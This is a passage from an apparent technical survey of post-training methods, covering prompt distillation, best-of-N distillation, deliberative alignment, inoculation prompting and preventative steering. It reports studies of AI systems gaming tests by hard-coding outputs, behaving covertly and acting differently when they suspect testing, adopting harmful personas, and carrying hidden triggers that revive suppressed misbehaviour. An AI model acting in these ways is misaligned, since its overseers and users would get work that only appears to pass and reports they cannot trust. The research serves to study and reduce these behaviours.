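| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Narrow student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Broad student | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Forward KL heavily penalises a student for missing anything the teacher might write, so it favours the broad student. For a safety prompt, the narrow student favoured by reverse KL is usually better because it rarely produces the bad answer, although its answers are less varied.

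### What distilling a system prompt achieves

Ye and colleagues distilled one system prompt for multiple-choice medical questions and another for safety. In each test, the teacher was a frozen copy of the student. The table shows the percentage accuracy on 500 held-out questions.

| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
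| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

On-policy distillation did better in five of the six rows, and the two methods differ by a single question in the other. In the "safety" task, the model only decides whether a statement, such as a tweet, violates safety standards. The results show that training can teach a model a prompt's rules for classifying text, but they are not evidence that the models became harder to misuse.

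A model that learns the behaviour produced by one prompt may lose other abilities. To check for this, Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B and tested the student on the medical questions. The student trained on-policy stayed near its starting accuracy and scored about 4 points higher than a student trained the ordinary way.

They ran IF-Eval, a test of following precise instructions, on a different set of models. Each model solved maths problems or played simple text games, wrote down general lessons from its attempts, and received those lessons as a prompt of up to 16,384 tokens. Distillation then trained the lessons into the weights. On Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, a 1.7-billion-parameter model won 6.3% of games without the lessons, 31.4% with the best available set, and 38.3% after on-policy distillation. Its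 IF-Eval score fell from 67.3 to 66.7, compared with 65.4 after ordinary distillation. The two methods differed less on maths and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where their IF-Eval scores were within half a point of each other and neither fell by as much as a full point.

The teacher's weights have to stay fixed. When Ye and colleagues had the teacher share the student's changing weights, training sometimes diverged, and the Sokoban win rate reached only 18.8%, compared with 53.9% with a frozen teacher.

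### Whether the student can outperform the prompted model

In every row of the table, the distilled student beat the prompted model it was trained to imitate. This is odd, since perfect imitation would only match the prompted model. For the lessons experiment, Ye and colleagues suggest as an explanation that the student trains on additional problems the original model didn't have access to. But those problems come without correct answers, so the student can't learn the answers from them. It might instead learn to apply the prompt more consistently. A prompt's effect varies somewhat erratically from query to query, and training on thousands of queries may average out some of that noise.

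Part of the student's advantage may also come from how its score was chosen. In the maths and game experiments, Ye and colleagues saved the student every 2 steps over 50 steps of training and selected the version with the highest *test* accuracy. The student's score is the best of about 25, while the prompted model's score was not selected this way. With 128 test games, a win rate of around 35% has a standard error of about 4 points, so selection could account for much of the student's 7-point lead in Frozen Lake.

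A later experiment supports this doubt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, built on the same code and the same medical and safety data, but averaged the last three saved versions. The distilled student scored 0.3 to 2.5 points below the prompted model in seven of eight comparisons. They had also optimised the prompts for each model, which may have left less room for training to improve on them. In the five cases where the prompt had added more than 8 points, distillation kept about three quarters of the gain or more. Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing from either prompt, and distillation lowered its accuracy to 1 to 2 points below the untouched model. They also measured 60.8% for the unprompted Llama-3.2-3B on the safety task, about twice the 30.7% in the earlier table, so that row's jump to 83% is a poor guide to what distillation usually adds. It is safest to expect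 the student to perform slightly worse than its prompted teacher.

### Supplying the prompt again

Wang and colleagues found that restoring a prompt the student has already absorbed often makes the student less accurate. In 8 of the 14 combinations of model and task they tested, accuracy fell and many answers that had been correct without the prompt became wrong. On the medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.8% to 65.3%, and 15.7% of its previously correct answers became wrong.

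This can happen because the loss function compares the student without the prompt to the teacher with the prompt, and does not constrain how the student behaves *with* the prompt. The same weights process both kinds of input, so training also changes how the student responds to the prompt. If the model already behaves as intended, adding the prompt may then push it too far, though Wang and colleagues do not establish this.

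Some of their harm rates overstate the harm. They scored each text game on a single randomly sampled attempt, so a model can win without the prompt and lose with it by luck. The highest rate, 41.2%, comes from Frozen Lake, where the student won 52.6% of games with the prompt. If the attempts with and without the prompt were independent, the student would lose with the prompt in 47% of the games it won without it. The fall in the win rate, from 63.8% to 52.6%, is better evidence of harm. The medical and safety tests used greedy decoding, which avoids this problem.

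Their remedy, no-context anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

β × KL(student without the prompt ‖ student with the prompt)

In this term, β is a weight, usually 0.5. The term treats the unprompted behaviour as fixed and trains only the prompted behaviour, pulling it towards the unprompted one. This requires one extra pass through the model per training step. The share of correct answers that the prompt made wrong fell in 12 of the 14 settings, and the average drop across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. For Llama-3.2-3B on the medical questions, it fell from 15.7% to 1.6%, and accuracy with the prompt rose to 75.3%.

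Anchoring hurts performance when the student has learned only part of what the prompt provides. In one Frozen Lake test, the student won 73.4% of games without the prompt and 86.5% with it, but anchoring lowered the win rate with the prompt to 70.1%. All these results come from a single training run per setting.

Wang and colleagues also found more forgetting than Ye and colleagues did. After Llama-3.1-8B learned the medical prompt on-policy, its accuracy on the safety task fell substantially, although anchoring prevented much of the loss. Training on the student's own responses therefore does not reliably protect other abilities. A developer who distils a prompt should test the model with and without the prompt, particularly if customers may keep sending it.

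### The distribution that best-of-N produces

Repeated sampling can be distilled in much the same way, but the target distribution has to be derived first. A prompted teacher outputs its probabilities directly, while best-of-N selects a response without computing how likely it was to produce that response.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive that probability. Let rank(y) be the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than y. When exact repeats are rare, as they are with long responses,

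best-of-N(y) = reference(y) × N × rank(y)^(N−1)

The response y is selected if it is one of the N draws, which gives the factor N, and none of the other N−1 draws scores higher. With N = 4, the top response becomes four times as likely as before, and a response at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely. A median response becomes half as likely, and one at the 10th percentile keeps 0.4% of its former probability.

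This has the form of the RLHF target, with log rank(y) as the reward and β = 1/(N−1), so choosing N sets the strength of the KL penalty. The logarithm also makes best-of-N better at avoiding bad responses than at finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises the reward by 3.9, while moving from the median to the top raises it by only 0.7. Because only the ranking counts, the size of the gap between two responses' reward model scores makes no difference.

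### BOND

BOND (best-of-N distillation) trains a model to match this distribution using a mixture of the forward and reverse KL divergences. The forward part amounts to supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N winners. The reverse part is reinforcement learning on the student's own responses, with log rank as the reward. The algorithm estimates a response's rank by sampling a few reference responses and counting how many score lower. In a test on summarising news articles with N = 8, an equal mixture brought the student close to the target by both measures, while forward KL alone produced noticeably lower-ranked responses.

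A large N increases the compute needed for training and makes the estimates unreliable, because raising the rank to the power N−1 magnifies small errors in it. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by distilling repeatedly. Best-of-2 sampling from a model that already reproduces best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4 sampling from the original, and ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 distillation would be equivalent to best-of-1,024. In the practical version, J-BOND, the model being imitated (the anchor) is a slowly moving average of the student's past weights, so the target advances during training.

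J-BOND needs only three responses per prompt: one from the student and two from the anchor. The better of the anchor's two responses serves as a supervised example. The student's response receives a reward of −log 16 if it scores worse than both of the anchor's, and 0 otherwise. The value −log 16 makes a median response's average reward equal its log rank, log 0.5. Such a response loses to both with probability 1/4, and −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5.

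On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, J-BOND reached higher rewards for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did at any of four penalty strengths. Google also used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1 in two sizes and CodeGemma 1.1, so the method has worked outside research. But the Gemma 7B comparison is with other training methods, so it does not show how much of the benefit of real best-of-N sampling the student retained.

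### BoNBoN

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give a stronger reason to choose best-of-N as the target. For every N, its win rate is within one percentage point of the highest possible at the same KL divergence, again assuming that exact repeats are negligible. The gap is largest at N = 2.

Their method works from a fixed dataset. For each prompt the reference model writes N responses, and a reward model picks out the best and the worst. The loss combines two terms:

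α × (−log model(best)) + (1 − α) × (G − (N−1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)))²

where

G = log(model(best) ÷ model(worst)) − log(reference(best) ÷ reference(worst))

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the winner. In the second, G measures how much further apart training has moved the best and worst responses. The number subtracted from G is the average value G would have if the model reproduced best-of-N exactly, which is 1 for N = 2 and about 18.2 for N = 8. The choice of N therefore fixes how strongly training pushes the two responses apart, whereas in DPO the developer has to tune this strength.

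Neither term works well alone. The first, supervised fine-tuning on winners, barely improved the model because it discards the information in the losing responses. The second constrains only a ratio, so training can make both responses less likely as long as the worse one's probability falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to shift to very long responses. Adding the first term prevents this by keeping the best response likely.

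BoNBoN was tested on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with dialogue and summarisation tasks. With N = 8, the trained model reached a win rate of about 85% on the dialogue task, close to the 89% that best-of-8 sampling reaches in theory, and its responses hardly grew in length. DPO models with similar win rates wrote responses up to nearly twice as long. The setting was favourable, however, because the same reward model selected the training responses and judged the results, so a response that it scored highly by mistake counted as a success.

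DPO also improved when Gui and colleagues trained on the best and worst of eight responses from the model itself instead of the original human-labelled pairs. Some of BoNBoN's advantage over standard DPO therefore comes from the data rather than the loss, which is consistent with what Ye and colleagues found for prompts.

### BoNBoN and DPO on programming tasks

A larger comparison on code is less encouraging. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) applied both methods to the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of five models. Each model generated its own training responses and went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred ones before DPO or BoNBoN. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval's 164 short programming tasks solved at the first attempt.

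| Model | Pretrained: start | DPO | BoNBoN | Instruction-tuned: start | DPO | BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 72.0 | 73.8 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.2 | 53.0 | 51.8 | 61.0 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 39.0 | 37.2 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 33.5 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 46.3 | 43.9 | 41.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 69.5 |

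BoNBoN made four of the five instruction-tuned models worse and improved none. It did no better than DPO on any of the five. Most of the differences are only a few problems, but the direction is consistent. In a separate test, a language model rated code quality out of ten. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 rose from 5.42 to 6.53 with DPO and 6.46 with BoNBoN, but none of the other four instruction-tuned models gained more than 0.03.

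This is a weak test of best-of-N distillation, however. Sivapiran and Uddin paired a random response that passed the tests with a random one that failed. The constant in BoNBoN's loss is correct only for the best and worst of N ranked responses, so training on these pairs no longer targets the best-of-N distribution. They also did not measure best-of-N sampling itself. The study shows the effect of applying BoNBoN's loss to ordinary pass-or-fail data, but leaves open how well a model could learn to reproduce the results of a real search over programs.

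### Written principles

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, combines a prompt with filtering of the model's outputs. The prompt is a safety specification that describes which requests to refuse, which to answer and in what style. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues started with a reasoning model (one that writes out a chain of thought before answering) that had no safety training. They gave it each request with the relevant part of the specification and had it reason about the rules before answering. A judge model with access to the specification filtered out poor results. They then removed the specification from the input and fine-tuned the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the judge scored the answers without access to the reasoning.

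Because the reasoning refers to the rules, the model learns to recall and apply them rather than only copy the resulting behaviour. OpenAI reported that its o1 models, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. Unlike the other methods here, this one still needs substantial computation at inference time, because the model uses tokens to reason about the specification even though the specification is no longer in the prompt.

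In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the same approach to scheming, using a short specification against covert actions such as deliberately withholding information relevant to a task. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations that differed from the training data. The trained models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself lowered the rate, so some of the drop may not reflect better values.

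### Limits of distillation

A student model can learn only what the prompt or the search already achieves, and it learns the effects of a bad prompt as readily as those of a good one. When Ye and colleagues prompted a model with its raw attempts at earlier problems instead of lessons drawn from them, its maths accuracy fell from 75.1% to 70.5%. Training the model to reproduce the effects of that prompt would have made the loss permanent. Best-of-N is similarly limited by the reference model's coverage.

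How the inference-time method works also affects what the student can learn from it. In *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to an image generator controlled by an agent that rewrites requests, checks the resulting images and tries again. Distilling the agent's final prompts raised the generator's average score on plain requests from 60.52 to 65.09 over four benchmarks. But this transfers only the benefit of better prompts. When the agent does well because it checked five images and kept the only good one, the prompt contains no record of the checking. Distilling the benefit of that selection would require a method like BOND, which would teach the student to produce good images more often but not to detect bad ones.

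Repeated distillation can improve a model beyond what one round achieves, since each improved student becomes the starting point for the next search. The image generator's agent found further improvements after its first set of lessons had been trained into the weights, but in the experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, the second round of training did worse than the first. Repetition can also exaggerate preferences or make training unstable. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses these risks for IPO, a relative of DPO and the source of the second term in BoNBoN's loss. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, and each round of training uses the previous round's model both as the reference and as the source of new responses. Under the paper's formula, every round multiplies the odds of A over B by the same factor. With a moderately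 strong update the factor is 1.65, and after ten rounds a model that began at even odds gives A more than 99% of the probability, although 40% of people prefer B. If preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the model can keep swinging between the three. The paper's results for DPO are similar. A fixed reference or some responses from outside sources can keep the process stable.

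The last limitation is that distilled behaviour is hard to change. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that when preferences change, best-of-N needs only an updated reward model, whereas a trained model needs retraining. A system prompt is even easier to change, because a developer can edit it in a minute. After distillation, the old instructions remain in the weights, so a new prompt has to override them, and the drift measured in *When Context Returns* makes the new prompt's effect harder to predict. Distillation is therefore worthwhile when a developer expects to keep the behaviour for enough queries to recover the cost of training.

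## Using prompts and steering vectors only while fine-tuning

A developer can use a prompt or steering vector during fine-tuning to keep an unwanted behaviour out of a model's weights, whereas context distillation uses a prompt to put a behaviour into them. Models often learn more from training data than the developer wants. For example, a model trained on solutions to programming tasks may learn to cheat on tests as well as to write Python, and removing every bad example can be expensive or impossible. The developer therefore induces the unwanted behaviour with a prompt or vector during fine-tuning, then removes the prompt or vector before anyone uses the model. Because the behaviour is already present, training does less to build it into the weights.

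### Inoculation prompting

Two groups introduced the version with prompts in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on programming problems with dishonest solutions. For example, a problem might ask for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and include one test that checks whether the function returns 7 when given 3 and 7. The dishonest solution always returns 7, so it passes the test but fails on most other inputs.

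Ordinary fine-tuning on such pairs teaches the model to cheat whenever someone asks for a function. Inoculation prompting keeps the solution but adds an instruction to the request to write code that works only on the given test, so the solution becomes a correct answer. At inference time, users send the request without the added instruction.

To see why this helps, suppose the model initially cheats on 1% of plain requests and 80% of requests that tell it to cheat, and that training continues until it cheats on 90% of the training prompts. The change in the log-odds of cheating (the logarithm of the odds) measures how much training has to change the model.

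| Training prompts | Cheating before | Cheating after | Change in log-odds | Cheating on plain requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1% | 90% | 6.8 | 90% |
| With the added instruction | 80% | 90% | 0.8 | 2.2% |

The last figure holds only if the change of 0.8 applies equally to plain requests and the instruction makes the model cheat before training. An instruction that left the cheating rate at 1% would provide no benefit.

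Every solution in the experiment's training data cheated. Even so, with two of the four inoculation prompts, the fine-tuned model solved more problems correctly than the original model, probably because the examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code. All four prompts did better than training on plain requests and adding a safety instruction at inference time. Wichers and colleagues also reduced three other habits: giving restaurant reviews higher scores for mentioning ambience, agreeing with users' wrong answers in maths, and writing abusive replies on Reddit. Small changes in wording mattered. On the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

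Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested in *Inoculation Prompting* whether the method can separate two traits that always occur together. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time, but when they added the Spanish prompt to the Spanish half, it reliably answered in French.

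The same paper applies the method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model harmful in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. A single training prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced this effect on three datasets. The first contained insecure code, the second reward hacking (gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the task, as with the hard-coded function), and the third only unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned each narrow behaviour, perhaps because the prompt described malice in general.

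### Reward hacking at Anthropic

Anthropic applied inoculation prompting to reinforcement learning in a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Models that learned to hack rewards in its production training environments became misaligned on other tasks too. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional misalignment* that telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude. In the study, the prompt was present both when the model generated its attempts and when it trained on them, but not in the evaluations.

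MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried an offline variant, which did worse. They took finished attempts, rewrote the prompts to permit hacking, and ran supervised fine-tuning on the result. The model was still misaligned, especially on agentic tasks, in which it acts over many steps. Ordinary safety training after the model had learned to hack removed the misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some agentic ones.

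In reinforcement learning, the model chooses what to try, so a prompt that permits hacking can shift exploration towards the unwanted strategy, as Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Inoculation Adapters*. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which two Qwen models trained on arithmetic puzzles hacked nearly 100% of the time with the training prompt and almost never without it. The inoculation worked, but if nearly every rewarded attempt was a hack, the models got little practice at solving the puzzles honestly.

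### Preventative steering

A steering vector can take the place of the training prompt. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced this method, preventative steering, in 2025 as part of their work on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that extraction needs only a description of the trait in words. The procedure goes as follows:

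1. Collect responses that show the trait and responses that do not, and record the model's internal activations for both groups.
2. Average the activations in each group and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages at some layer were (2, 5) and (2, 1), the vector would be (0, 4).
3. Compare the vectors from different layers and keep the one that changes behaviour most when added to the activations.

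Writing v for the vector and c for the strength of steering, the two ways to suppress a trait are

preventative steering: activation + c × v in training, unchanged activation in use

steering after training: unchanged activation in training, activation − c × v in use

Fine-tuning on sycophantic data normally changes the weights so that activations move in the direction of v. If the developer has already added v, the model can fit the data without that change to the weights. Removing v after training moves the activations back towards where they were before fine-tuning.

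In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi extended the tests to learning new facts and to training on harmless data. They favour steering during training because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether it also preserves safety. They fine-tuned three models on data showing sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, fine-tuning raised trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table gives the trait score at strength 3, and the percentage of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded without steering and at strength 3.

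| Model | Trait | Trait score, strength 3 | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

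General ability held up, with MMLU accuracy varying by at most 2.1 points as the strength changed, but most of each trait usually remained. Subtracting the vector at inference time appears much more effective, since it brought trait scores below 6% with coherent output in five of six cases. In the sixth, hallucination on Llama, coherence fell to 40%. However, Tang and colleagues subtracted the vector from the original models, which had never trained on the trait data, and did not measure MMLU when they did so. Settling which method is better would require subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model, and that comparison is missing.

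The hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the fall in successful harmful requests came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had eroded refusals and that steering counteracted this. On another test, XSTest, however, the 14B model still complied with about 40% of unsafe prompts. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes for sycophancy may be noise.

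### Testing the shared explanation

Wichers and colleagues describe preventative steering as a variant of inoculation prompting that changes activations instead of words. In both, supplying the trait during fine-tuning removes the pressure to learn it. If this is right, prompts that bring out the trait more strongly before fine-tuning should work better when used during it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt brought out the trait and how well it worked in four cases. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo prompt, which resembled an effective one but did not mention the flaw in the code, did not reduce emergent misalignment.

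In a further experiment, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish whenever the system prompt was "You are Bob". After this training, the prompt worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which it had not done before. The equivalent prompt for capital letters, "You are Alice", had a weaker effect.

Other results fit this explanation less well. None of the inoculation prompts made the untuned Qwen2 model cheat, yet some of them still worked. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, propose a second mechanism, which they call conditionalisation. If the same prompt accompanies every training example, the model may come to show everything it learned only when that prompt is present. Any fixed text can cause this, and it affects wanted and unwanted traits alike. After examining seven setups, they conclude that inoculation prompting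 involves both mechanisms.

Riché and colleagues tested traits that a prompt could not bring out: a cipher the model did not know, hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, and sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions poorly. As the first explanation predicts, inoculation prompting performed badly on all three. Preventative steering worked on the cipher and the hate speech. The cipher result is puzzling because the steering vectors came from inoculation prompts, none of which had made the model use the cipher. Conditionalisation may therefore explain part of the effect of steering too.

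### Suppressed traits can return

Conditionalisation implies that restoring the training prompt will restore the trait. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions included an instruction to answer in a distinctive format. After ordinary training, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question included that instruction.

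Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts reduced this rate to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. When Dubiński and colleagues restored the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%, far above the rate after ordinary training. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the trained models, but others identified as Hitler up to 90% of the time. Misalignment on other questions changed less. It was 11% after ordinary training, 6% after inoculation and 13% with the prompt restored. A second inoculation prompt worked better, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

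Triggers can also look harmless. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers when told "You are a direct, honest assistant". That prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts would miss this behavior.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains which prompts act as triggers. In Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, the trait returned most strongly under prompts that put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity between these states predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did, though the evidence is correlational. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word, represented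 by a new token, to mark training examples as quarantined. Misaligned behaviour still often returned when a prompt negated the marked instruction or replaced the token with an English synonym, although the strength of the effect varied widely between runs.

Part of Anthropic's better result may come from training on the model's own responses. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, restoring that prompt after training produced misalignment on other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when Qwen3-32B had written them. Training on GPT-4.1's own answers also stopped similar and opposite prompts from triggering misalignment. In a related experiment, training on the model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

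Anthropic's models also reasoned before answering. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training data reduced misalignment under the restored prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues compare the 3.1% with 18.4% in an earlier experiment, but misalignment had already fallen to 6.3% without the reasoning. None of their experiments used reinforcement learning. Anthropic measured its reduction of 75 to 90% without the training prompt, so that result doesn't show how its models behave when a prompt resembles the training prompt.

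### Effects on wanted learning

Conditionalisation should also weaken the trait the developer wants to teach, and sometimes it does. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, it learned to write in capitals less well, though Qwen2.5-7B did not have this problem. According to *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, rephrasing the inoculation prompt across the training data is an effective remedy, because the model then has no fixed text to tie the wanted trait to.

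This loss does not always occur. In nine setups where the same data contained a wanted and an unwanted trait, Riché and colleagues found that inoculation prompting kept, on average, about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning. Preventative steering suppressed the unwanted trait more but also kept less of the wanted one. These averages are very uncertain. Wichers and colleagues applied inoculation prompts to clean data, which had no unwanted trait to suppress, and found no significant loss on the main tasks, although the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

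Suppressing a bad answer also doesn't necessarily teach a model to give a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* revisits the maths task with a benchmark designed to prevent shortcuts. To do well, a model has to both reject the user's false answer and give the right one. Models trained with inoculation rarely did both.

### Removing the trigger

The most direct repair is to train the model to ignore the inoculation prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes starting from an inoculated model, restoring the prompt and training the model to respond as it does without the prompt. This resembles the anchoring that Wang and colleagues used for distilled prompts. Another approach is to make the unwanted trait harder to trigger by accident. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds a password to the inoculation prompt. The correct password brought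 out more of the trait than any tested alternative, but some of the trait still appeared without it.

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter. They first train this inoculation adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and attach it while a second adapter trains on the real task. They deploy only the second adapter. This works even for traits that no prompt can bring out, because the first adapter can learn them from examples. It also leaves no training prompt for users to reuse. In three setups where inoculation prompting created unintended triggers, the researchers found none with the basic version of their method, and an automated search for harmful prompts found no new ones.

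How well the method works depends on which trait the adapter was trained on. A frozen adapter with random weights gave results similar to ordinary fine-tuning, and one trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the target trait less than the correct adapter did. The basic method keeps less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. A variant that learns when to apply each adapter recovers most of this loss, but it also brings back some triggers, though they are weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

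## Fine-tuning a model for the sampling procedure it will be used with

BOND and BoNBoN train a model to reproduce the results of best-of-N sampling from a single sample. Other developers intend to keep drawing N samples at inference time. Ordinary training optimizes each response as if the user will see it, even though the reward model will discard most of them. The model that gives the best single response may therefore not be the best one for best-of-N sampling. This is a reason to choose the inference-time procedure first and then fine-tune the model for it.

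Suppose a model can use two methods to solve a set of problems. Method A works on 60% of the problems and method B on the other 40%, but the model can't predict which method a problem needs. Training that maximises the average reward makes the model always use A, which solves 60% of the problems no matter how many samples the developer draws. A model that picks A or B at random for each sample solves only 50% with one sample. But with four samples and a checker that identifies correct answers, it solves 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

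Maximizing average reward does not encourage variety, because mixing in a second-best response always lowers the average. The KL penalty in RLHF preserves some variety, but ordinary training applies the same penalty whether the developer plans to draw one sample or a hundred.

### Evidence that training narrows a model's output

In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024), Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues measured this loss with pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N responses is correct. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to write code. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered its pass@16 on HumanEval from 61.6% to 59.8%. It also slightly lowered pass@32 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The drop on HumanEval is only three of the benchmark's 164 tasks, so it could be chance, though one would expect training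 to raise the figure.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning did clearly worse than no tuning on MATH. Chow and colleagues attribute this to overfitting or poor generalisation, so the result doesn't clearly show that the model's responses became less varied. *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which RLHF and other fine-tuning reduced the diversity of a model's responses.

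Ousherovitch and Tewari report that a Mistral model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning solved 35.8% of MATH problems within 32 samples, while one trained for use with 16 samples solved 40.0%. They attribute the difference to the first model concentrating its probability on a few responses. But they compared two trained models, so the result doesn't show how much variety either lost during training.

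A developer can add variety without training by raising the temperature, which evens out the token probabilities before sampling. When Chow and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any response was correct, higher temperatures worked better as N grew. When a learned verifier had to pick the answer, high temperatures made accuracy fall as N grew, because more of the responses were poor and the verifier sometimes chose one of them. Raising the temperature makes bad continuations more likely along with good ones, whereas training could in principle teach the model to vary only in useful ways.

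### Preference training with a transformed reward

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, treat an inference-time procedure as a map T that turns one distribution over responses into another. If the model produces responses with distribution π, users receive responses with distribution T(π). Ordinary sampling leaves π unchanged. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of each response by N × rank^(N−1), the same factor that BOND uses. The objective is

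maximise: win rate of T(π) over T(reference) − β × KL(π ‖ reference)

Both models go through the sampling procedure before the comparison. The KL penalty applies to π itself because the same model may also be used for other tasks, with other sampling procedures or none.

The paper's first result is that, for any inference-time procedure, the model that maximises this objective also solves an ordinary RLHF problem with a transformed reward. To prove this, let π* be that model and use its implicit reward, β × log(π* ÷ reference), as the transformed reward. The solution to this RLHF problem is then π* itself. As a training method this is circular, because computing the reward requires π*, the model that training is supposed to find.

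A second theorem is more informative. It applies to procedures for which the necessary derivatives exist, and it describes the transformed reward of a response y as

R(y) = the rate at which the inference-time win rate rises as the model gives y more probability

with the rate measured at the optimum. The reward thus depends on the best model, and the best model depends on the reward. One could alternate between updating the two, but for a language model each update would require a sum over an enormous number of possible responses.

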